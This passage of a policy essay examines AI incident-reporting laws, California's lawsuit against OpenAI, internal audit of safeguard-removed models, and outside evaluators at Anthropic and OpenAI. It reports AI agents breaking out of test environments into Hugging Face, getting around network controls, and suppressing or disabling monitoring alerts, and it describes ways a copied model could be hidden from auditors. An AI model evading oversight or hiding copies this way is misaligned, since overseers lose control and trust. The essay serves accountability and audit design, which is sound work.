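If the company lent the model to an outside tester, it would still not have to publish the report that must accompany a release, because California and New York both define "deploy" to exclude giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. It would not have to tell either state if it deleted the model in December, or write down why if it decided to keep the model for another year.

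Both states treat unauthorised access to a model's weights as a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If somebody copied the weights in August, the company could discover the theft the next morning and have no duty under that provision to report it until somebody was hurt. For a model without safeguards, this is the most serious gap in either law, because officials would have the best chance of preventing harm before the thief used the model.

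### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

Transformer quotes a tweet by Mackenzie Arnold, who thought the July break-in at Hugging Face "(seemingly) wouldn't qualify" for reporting under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. In California and New York, three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the break-in, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

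The remaining kind, which is harder to rule out, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes cases where this happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. That exception probably wouldn't apply here, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could attack practice targets, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. But OpenAI could argue that the agents got around its network controls without deceiving anyone. It could also argue that a break-in carried out mainly to learn how a test was scored did not show materially increased catastrophic risk.

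"Seemingly" is therefore about right. If the law did apply, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report from about 20 July, when its investigators connected the attack to its models. It told the public the next day, but a public announcement isn't a report to the state. It is also unclear whether the law applied to the earlier warnings in May and June, which were not announced publicly at the time.

The narrow definition was deliberate. The Assembly paper lists, among the changes made to the bill, limiting some kinds of incident to those that result in harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators were reasonably concerned about burdening companies and the state with trivial reports. A duty to report every escape from a test environment would produce many reports, since California alleges that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing.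 But an official could manage to read 80 short reports, and might notice a pattern across them before the next serious incident.

### Confidentiality, and a common report

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the internal-use reports public. Transformer reports that companies fiercely opposed this, and legislators dropped it in negotiations. The companies' objection is partly reasonable, because a useful report on an unreleased model could help a thief or a competitor. A company may also write more candidly for one official than for the public. Both states let companies black out parts of published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

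But secrecy from the public doesn't justify a thin report to the state. If only a few officials can read a summary, the company can safely put more in it, including the number of helpful-only models and their deletion dates. Woodside complains that nobody outside can tell whether companies do this: "We just don't know." A regulator could publish how many summaries each year covered stored models as well as those in use, without naming any developer.

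The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wrote *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* to let a company produce one internal-use report for California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. The developer would write a new report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and argue in it that this use was safe. The guide organises the evidence around two sources of threat, including malicious insiders, and three factors that together make harm possible. It recommends that developers give the details on insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence.

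The guide would be a clear improvement on reports with no set content. A helpful-only version should often count as "riskier" than the public model, so making one could trigger a new report. However, the guide allows developers to concentrate on their most capable or highest-risk internal model. This keeps the work manageable, but it suits a report on current use better than a record of every stored model. A helpful-only model from January might be the riskiest in the company until a stronger one arrives in June, and the company could then stop reporting on the January model without having deleted it. An exemption register would have to keep covering such models after the reports stop.

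### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two laws older than SB 53, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances (conduct that endangers the public at large). It doesn't name SB 53, but the unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

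Bonta says OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, which made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". He also accuses the company of misleading the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight, breaking its own internal policies, and obstructing his investigation.

The last claim is the most relevant to record-keeping. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It allegedly refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the same accusation. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, much stronger than any power SB 53 gives the emergency office. If Bonta's account is accurate, the state used its subpoenas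 to get a count of more than 80 incidents but not a description of each one.

The complaint gives only one side, and some of its language goes beyond the known facts. OpenAI missed warnings, but it is less certain that they made this attack foreseeable, because the staff who handled the alerts did not know how much the agents were communicating. The claim that OpenAI deceived the public may be easier to test, since a court can compare the company's published assurances with what it did. OpenAI has said that its existing monitoring programs did not run on the July tests.

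Bonta also cites a later report by OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This comes closer than the July attack to the deception that SB 53 makes reportable, because these agents were not in a test designed to provoke deception. The state would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

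OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with misbehaving models and would continue to share information with the Attorney General, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. Before the lawsuit, OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents, and OpenAI has published more about its own than SB 53 clearly required, but neither point answers the accusation that it withheld details of the rest.

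Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it pay penalties and give up any profits from the conduct he describes. No ruling had been reported by 23 November, when The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covered his newsletter about the case. If the suit goes ahead, each side will normally have to hand over relevant documents before trial. The state could then ask who approved the July tests and on what terms, information that no AI law had required OpenAI to record.

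## How an internal auditor could check what is held

A company's internal auditor could routinely ask staff who approved a test, whereas California's Attorney General may need a lawsuit to find out who approved OpenAI's July tests. The auditor could also search the company's storage systems for models that nobody has mentioned. Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety committees and senior staff responsible for safety, but neither appears to have described an internal auditor who checks which dangerous models it keeps.

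### What Gomez and colleagues propose

Jonas Schuett made an early case for such auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). The department he describes usually reports to the board's audit committee, and its head is typically called the chief audit executive. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues draw on professional standards and on practice in banking and other industries to work out how the department might operate at an AI developer. They did not try the design at an AI company, so their ratings of each option's costs and risks are informed judgements.

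Gomez and colleagues sort audits into three levels. Model-level audits examine whether safeguards and dangerous-capability tests work. System-level audits cover access controls, logging, monitoring and the security of weights, and governance-level audits cover who may decide what. An audit of exemptions needs evidence about both systems and governance, because an exemption can be validly signed while the wrong people are able to open the files. Governance audits are the cheapest, but they can miss what the computers are doing. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies but left known software flaws unpatched and suffered a breach in 2017.

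A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees stay inside the company's security systems and get to know its teams, but outsiders may object that the company is assessing itself. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but sensitive information has to leave the company, and the firm may also hope to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer an in-house chief audit executive who brings in specialists when needed. This person can follow up old findings and change the mix of staff as models become more capable. The executive can also limit access to the most sensitive files to internal auditors, or be the only one to see them, and give the specialists only what they need.

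Withholding files from specialists works less well when they are reviewing exemptions. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, which relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions. A reviewer can test an argument that way, but will not learn about a model the company has forgotten.

High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model comes out about every 110 days, so three could appear between annual audits. They suggest more frequent audits for the riskiest areas or after serious incidents, quick reviews lasting six to eight weeks, and continuous automated checks. For exemptions, an auditor could sensibly combine a continuous automated search for unregistered models with a twice-yearly test of register entries, including those opened and closed since the last test.

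Under the proposal, generalist auditors would read policies and records on ordinary company systems, while technical evaluators would inspect weights and test logs in a clean room, a computer environment with no outside network and no way to export data. If the company withholds technical evidence, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

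The proposal has a gap in how it covers kept models. It starts from an "audit universe", an inventory of everything that could be audited, but the examples are functions such as incident response, not individual models. The three audits in the sample plan take 280 days and cover hacking evaluations, classifiers and incident response. These are only illustrations, but an auditor who copied them could work for most of a year without counting the company's models.

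### Who oversees safety now

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, an independent trust generally elects the majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

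Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk other companies already create. Sharma asks who makes sure the company gets these approvals before it proceeds. An internal auditor could do that. Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team already criticises the company's risk assessments, but its published role is to challenge the reasoning about particular models rather than to check that the company has assessed every model.

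OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a head of preparedness. Dylan Scandinaro became head of preparedness in February, and his duties include ensuring that the company develops and deploys AI safely (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). He could not also be the internal auditor, because the auditor would be checking his work. OpenAI's board-level oversight had a similar problem at first. The Safety and Security Committee it formed in 2024 included chief executive Sam Altman and the heads of several safety and security teams (IT Brew, 2024, *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*). OpenAI now says that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety decisions.

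California law also requires both companies to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. This helps only if someone knows about the problem and decides to report it. The CIA found its toxin because an officer mentioned the project, but that happened five years late.

In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking AI developers' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, and Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Anthropic became one on 19 November 2026. It probably has internal auditors for its finances, or soon will. Extending their work to models should be easier than starting a new department.

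### What the register has to contain

The auditor first copies the exemption register directly from the system that stores it, before telling the research teams about the audit. If new entries appear in the week after the announcement, the auditor can ask why they weren't recorded earlier.

Each entry needs enough detail for the auditor to compare it with a record that someone else keeps. An entry for a helpful-only model might look like this.

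| Field | Example | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Bio-test model 4, and any code names | Names in training logs and team documents |
| Purpose | Measure whether the model helps beginners plan a biological attack | The test plan and its results |
| Safeguards off | Refusal training removed, monitoring still on | Settings on the machines that ran the model |
| Approver | Head of security, 3 February, under version 2 of the rules | The approval system, and the rules in force that day |
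| Users | Six named employees | The access log |
| Copies | Two, with locations and fingerprints | The storage inventory |
| Expiry | 17 March | The date of the last recorded use |
| Disposal | Both copies deleted on 16 March | Deletion and backup logs |

An entry is defective if one of these comparisons fails in a way that matters, for example because a seventh person used the model or the approver had no authority to sign. A misspelt name wouldn't count. The auditor should decide what counts as a defect before starting, because teams will argue about it once there are results.

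### How many entries to test

Suppose 6 of the 120 exemptions in the register are defective. The auditor doesn't know this, and has time to test 47 entries, which a computer picks at random.

To find the chance of missing all six, imagine placing the defective entries one at a time among the 120 places in the register. The auditor will check 47 places and leave 73 unchecked. The first defective entry has a 73 in 120 chance of landing in an unchecked place. If it does, 72 of the remaining 119 places are unchecked, so the second has a 72 in 119 chance, and so on for all six:

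73/120 × 72/119 × 71/118 × 70/117 × 69/116 × 68/115 ≈ 0.047

A sample of 47 therefore gives the auditor a 95.3 per cent chance of finding at least one defect. A sample of 46 would give a 94.9 per cent chance, so 47 is the smallest sample that reaches 95 per cent. If each entry took a day to test, the work would take about half as long as one of the 100-day audits in Gomez and colleagues' sample plan.

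On average, a sample of this size would include two or three of the six defects, so an auditor who finds one has probably not found them all. If the auditor finds none, the register is unlikely to have six or more, but it could easily have one or two. The sample would miss a single defective entry 61 per cent of the time, and the auditor would have to test 114 of the 120 entries to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

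A single defective entry could matter a great deal if it covers a helpful-only version of the company's best model, so the auditor should check such entries more thoroughly than those for old test questions. Suppose 20 of the 120 entries are for helpful-only models. The auditor could test all 20 and spend the remaining 27 tests on the other 100 entries. That would catch every defective entry for a helpful-only model, but if all six defects were among the other 100, the chance of finding any would fall to 86 per cent. Restoring it to 95 per cent would take 39 tests on that group, or 59 in total, and the extra 12 tests seem well worth doing.

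The auditor can check every expired entry instead of a sample, because a computer can list all those whose end date has passed. Suppose there are 30, and the company has recorded 22 as deleted, properly extended 5 and done nothing about the other 3. Those 3 are audit findings without further checks. For each of the 22, the auditor looks for the deletion record and then searches current storage and backups for the same fingerprints. A match means that at least one copy survived, but finding no match doesn't prove that every copy is gone.

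### Finding what nobody entered

Suppose the company has 130 holdings that need an exemption, but only 120 are in the register. An auditor who samples from the register can't find the other ten, even by testing all 120 entries perfectly.

The completeness test therefore starts from records that other people keep for other reasons and traces them back to the register. Financial auditors look for unrecorded debts in much the same way. A list of known debts can't show what is missing from it, so they examine payments made after the year end and check whether the company already owed the money at that date.

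| Starting record | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Storage inventory | Files large enough to be model weights, including forgotten ones | Laptops and unplugged drives |
| Training logs | Runs that reduced refusals, even if somebody later moved the result | Early snapshots, which never needed a separate run |
| Settings on machines that run models | Ordinary models used with classifiers or monitoring off | Models in storage that nobody runs |
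| Contracts with outside testers | Models and data on loan | Informal sharing |

The storage inventory should come from the staff who run the machines, not from the researchers who use them. Suppose it lists 3,000 sets of files big enough to be models, including the ten missing holdings. A computer can compare all 3,000 with the company's ordinary model inventory and the exemption register. If 2,940 match, a person has to examine the other 60. Perhaps 45 turn out to be duplicates and 5 are large datasets, which leaves the ten unregistered models. A random sample of 47 from the 3,000 would have only about a 15 per cent chance of including any of the ten.

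One search is rarely enough to find every model. In July 2026 OpenAI's staff reported that they had locked down a whole family of models, and six days later they found another checkpoint. An auditor can run two separate searches and use the overlap to estimate roughly how many unregistered models neither search found. Suppose a search of storage finds 12 unregistered models, a search of training logs finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The log search found 8 of the 12 models from the storage search, or two thirds. If its 10 models are also two thirds of all the unregistered models, the total is about 15. The two searches together found 14, so about one is probably still missing. The estimate assumes that a model missing from one record is no more likely to be missing from the other. It will be too low if someone deliberately hid a model from both.

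The auditor can also test the search by asking the storage staff to plant a few harmless, model-sized files in places where old projects tend to end up. If the search misses them, it would probably miss a real model there too.

It is much harder to check that a company has listed all its small holdings. A list of software flaws or a dangerous transcript may take up only a few kilobytes, and a company has millions of files that size. The auditor has to start from the work that produced the material. If the logs show 40 hacking tests and the company can say where the results of 37 went, it still has to account for the transcripts from the other three. This method would miss notes that a researcher typed up at home.

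### Altered copies

Gomez and colleagues suggest using file fingerprints to confirm that the model a company deployed is the one it tested for safety. In an exemption audit, fingerprints connect the register to particular files, even if someone has renamed them.

A model file's fingerprint no longer matches the one on record as soon as somebody changes the file. For example, a toy model might have three weights, 0.137, −0.522 and 0.904. A little more training might turn them into 0.138, −0.520 and 0.903, and compressing the original by rounding might give 0.1, −0.5 and 0.9. Both new versions behave much like the original, but their fingerprints are completely different from the original's. Saving the same numbers in another file format also changes the fingerprint.

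A better search compares the models' weights. Light retraining usually changes most weights only slightly, and rounding keeps them near their old values, so a program can flag files whose weights are suspiciously close to those of a registered model. This would catch most innocent copies, such as a compressed version an engineer made to save memory, but it would not stop a determined person from hiding one. That person could encrypt the file, or rearrange the network's units and their connections so that the model gives the same answers with its weights in different places. They could also train a new model to imitate the old one's answers, and its weights might be quite different.

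In those cases the auditor can ask both models the same questions and compare the answers, but this is weaker evidence because unrelated models often agree. Training logs are more useful because they may show which model someone started from or copied.

Similarity also can't show whether a file is dangerous, because a helpful-only version may be numerically very close to the public model it came from. To tell them apart, a technical evaluator has to run the unknown model in the clean room on a set of harmful requests and count the refusals. That takes far longer than comparing files, so it makes sense only for the few files that remain unexplained.

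### What hardware attestation can establish

Fingerprints identify files in storage, while hardware attestation can provide evidence about what a machine is running. Some processors contain a secret key that ordinary software can't read. When the machine starts, it calculates fingerprints of the software it loads, and the processor uses the key to sign a statement containing them. The auditor checks the signature against information from the manufacturer and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software. The auditor also supplies a fresh random number for the statement to include, so nobody can present an old statement as new.

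The attestation statement covers the model only if the loading program also fingerprints the weights and adds the result to the statement. An exemption could then allow a particular helpful-only model to run on certain machines as long as a monitoring program was also running. Attestation could have shown whether OpenAI's ExploitGym machines loaded a monitor, but not whether anyone read its alerts.

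Attestation doesn't cover machines that don't take part. If the company owns 500 machines and 480 return valid statements, any of the other 20 could be running an unregistered model. The auditor needs purchasing records to know that there are 500, and contracts to find any machines the company rents. Researchers have extracted signing keys from some processors in laboratory attacks, so an auditor should be more cautious about attestation when the person under suspicion has physical access to the machines.

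### Reporting to the board

The report should give the board numbers it can act on. "We tested 47 of 120 entries and found two defective, and we found ten models that were not in the register" is more useful than a general opinion that controls need strengthening. Gomez and colleagues' example of a finding also includes a risk rating, a recommendation, management's response and a named owner. The same auditor can check at the next audit whether the owner did what management promised.

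An auditor who finds an unregistered helpful-only model that any employee can open should tell the security team at once and the responsible board committee the same day. Sharma also recommends clear consequences for unauthorised overrides. Without them, a team that failed to register its model could do so after the audit and face no penalty.

At Anthropic, the auditor would do better to report to the safety and risk committee than to the full board, which the company's president chairs. The auditor must not approve exemptions, even when busy managers ask for help, because the auditor would then have to review their own decisions in the next audit.

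### Objections

Much of this work is ordinary computer auditing, such as comparing access logs with lists of names, and Gomez and colleagues expect existing skills to transfer well to system-level audits. But auditors may not understand the technology well enough to judge whether a biology team really needed a helpful-only model. An auditor without that knowledge could confirm that somebody approved the purpose but not that the purpose made sense. The company could lend the auditor an engineer, but one who recently worked on the safeguards might end up auditing their own work, so Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period. An outside specialist avoids this conflict and can leave when the question is answered.

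Giving auditors access to dangerous material would increase the number of people who can reach it, but most of the steps don't require that access. The storage system can calculate a fingerprint of each file and send the auditor only that, and the access log contains names and times but no weights. Somebody needs to run a model only when a file is unexplained. The auditor's notes are a bigger risk, because a thief who had both the register and a storage inventory would know what to steal and where to find it. The company should keep locations in a separate file and protect the audit papers as carefully as the models they describe.

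The most serious objection is that the auditor works for the company. The board committee can help by setting the auditor's pay and requiring its own consent before the auditor is dismissed. California's protections for employees who report catastrophic risks should also cover many in-house auditors, but not contractors, whom legislators removed from the law. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) serve on the body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, they argue that overseers need the power to bind the company, money it can't take back, and published decisions, none of which an internal auditor normally has.

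Hiring outsiders doesn't by itself remove the conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, which Anthropic has named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company. An internal auditor is still best placed to find a forgotten model, because the job comes with access to the storage records and enough time to go through them. But a confidential report to the board can't persuade the public that the search was honest.

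## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators can publish findings that an internal auditor can usually report only to the board. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that such evaluators would work inside their companies. Anthropic gave six people from METR roughly the access that its own risk assessment staff have. OpenAI gave four organisations narrower jobs, mostly concerning how its models behave and how well it monitors them. Neither company appears to have announced that anyone will check which helpful-only models it keeps, or whether it deletes them.

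### What METR learned from documents

METR's earlier work for Anthropic was mainly reading reports and asking questions about them. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful acts Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might carry out on its own that could later contribute to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by its Alignment Stress Testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence it had used to rule out a higher danger level for Opus 4. METR also interviewed key employees.

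After Anthropic answered METR's checklist of assumptions, METR asked for more detail on several points, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. METR published the checklist but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of them.

METR agreed that the risk was low. The final version of its review listed 3 significant problems and 9 minor ones, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

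For its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes some answers that revealed problems the report did not mention. Anthropic had scanned its training exercises for any that might encourage a model to seek power, but the scan failed on 4 per cent of them, and staff then did a basic check of those by hand. Anthropic also disclosed methodological flaws in a test of whether the model could secretly carry out a suspicious side task. The flaws probably made the model look more capable than it was, but they left METR slightly more worried about undetected errors in the other experiments.

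In May, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic document, on the risk of AI automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but it judged the evidence in Anthropic's document inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. In the sabotage review, METR had also given weight to the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. There will be no such evidence for a helpful-only or shelved model, because the public never uses it, so the company's own evidence would have to be much better.

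### Judging redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to redact from the 2025 report. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the company had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified. The redactions covered topics such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred.

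METR used the same criteria for the Opus 4.6 report, which had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm and added little to the public's understanding of the risk. But it noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little harm to itself.

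METR's review of the redactions is useful because readers otherwise can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing. But the review covers only text that Anthropic wrote and then redacted. METR said it had not assessed whether the facts it learned privately should have been in the report. If Anthropic had written "we keep four helpful-only versions of this model" and redacted it, METR could have judged that redaction, but the review would not have covered Anthropic's choice to leave the sentence out entirely.

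Anthropic's redactions were much heavier in November 2026, when METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

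Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable argument for redacting research methods, but it would be a weak reason to hide how many helpful-only models a company has, because the number would not help a competitor build anything.

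METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The two versions differ less than these quotations suggest, because Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR still said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July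 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic also told METR about some of its unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026, and one called Unreleased 2022. METR understood that Anthropic uses different code names for them internally. The labels were enough for a study of progress, but an auditor looking for Model 3 in a storage inventory would need its internal code name. Without it, the auditor would have the same trouble the CIA's investigator had with "P600". The fact that a model existed in 2022 also doesn't prove that Anthropic still has its weights.

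### Two visits to OpenAI in the summer

METR conducted an investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research initially had two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, Mother Jones reports.

The three investigators had six days to examine about 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. If they had split the reading and done nothing else for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each item. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

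Mother Jones suggests that the study was incomplete, which seems fair, although the investigators were open about their methods. Relying on AI agents is a bigger problem when investigating why a model did something than when checking whether a file is on a list. An ordinary program can compare a storage inventory with a register without making any judgements, so a search for unregistered models could cover far more material in six days than the investigators could.

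METR and Redwood were also testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, in a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that could not leave the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own that it had done so.

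Readers of that summary therefore can't tell whether anything is missing. At Anthropic, METR could at least say how much it had been unable to publish. OpenAI said it had repaired all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. An evaluator who stays, or has a right to return, could check the repairs.

### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced three tiers of outside evaluators, which Reuters describes in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and also get "employee-like" access.

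METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in defined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was redacted.

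The published accounts differ on what those categories mean for METR's access. Reuters says that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture "will remain off limits". A shorter version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists roughly the same categories as grounds for redaction, which would allow METR to read the material but not publish it. The difference could matter for exemptions. If METR can't read privileged documents, and a company's lawyers wrote the memo approving a helpful-only model, METR might never see who approved it or why. Nothing suggests that Anthropic handles approvals this way, but METR should ask for each approval to be recorded separately from any legal advice.

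SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that tested OpenAI's altered gpt-oss, is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication rights after this review. For now, SecureBio has the expertise to judge whether a biology team needed an unsafeguarded model, but it needs Anthropic's permission to publish its opinion.

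Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition fairly well, since it takes donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it free use of their models. Anthropic's choice of Accenture is harder to reconcile with the condition, because the two companies have a joint business group. More generally, the companies choose who evaluates them, so even an unpaid evaluator has some reason to be agreeable if it hopes to be invited back.

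### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, will look for signs that OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will assess misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and OpenAI intends to have METR test the monitoring system again. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training runs and find faults in them.

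Goodfire's job looks more like consulting than auditing. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same point in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but still welcomes the work. Apollo and Transluce have published their terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

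| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, and many transcripts |
| Conversations with employees | Anthropic encourages them | Employees OpenAI has approved; it must hear about others first | Researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones |
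| Publication | No veto, redactions in defined categories | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| If they disagree | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee |

OpenAI may not ask Apollo for a redaction "simply because a finding is unfavorable", but it may remove the evidence behind a conclusion. If it does, Apollo will have to publish a conclusion that readers can't check, as METR did in its study of Anthropic's research speed.

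Transluce will report which access it asked for, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. This is a good rule, and other evaluators could adopt it without weakening security. If an evaluator asks for a list of helpful-only models and the company refuses, the refusal is informative even if nobody outside the company learns how many such models exist.

Transluce also has the clearest route for disputes. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a disagreement goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so OpenAI's managers can't withhold an unfavorable result from the people who oversee them, even when they can keep it from the public.

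### When an employee tells an assessor something

Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests that it is accurate or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that an old helpful-only model is still on a server two months after it was supposedly deleted. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest that the model was deleted, or it can look for the file itself. But Apollo has access only to selected models and systems, which might not include that server. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could disclose the refusal but probably not what the engineer had said.

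The rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be wrong and an assessor shouldn't publish a rumour as a finding. The restriction on whom Apollo may talk to is more worrying. If the engineer wasn't on OpenAI's approved list, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which may deter somebody who wants to report a problem quietly. METR doesn't appear to face this restriction at Anthropic. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

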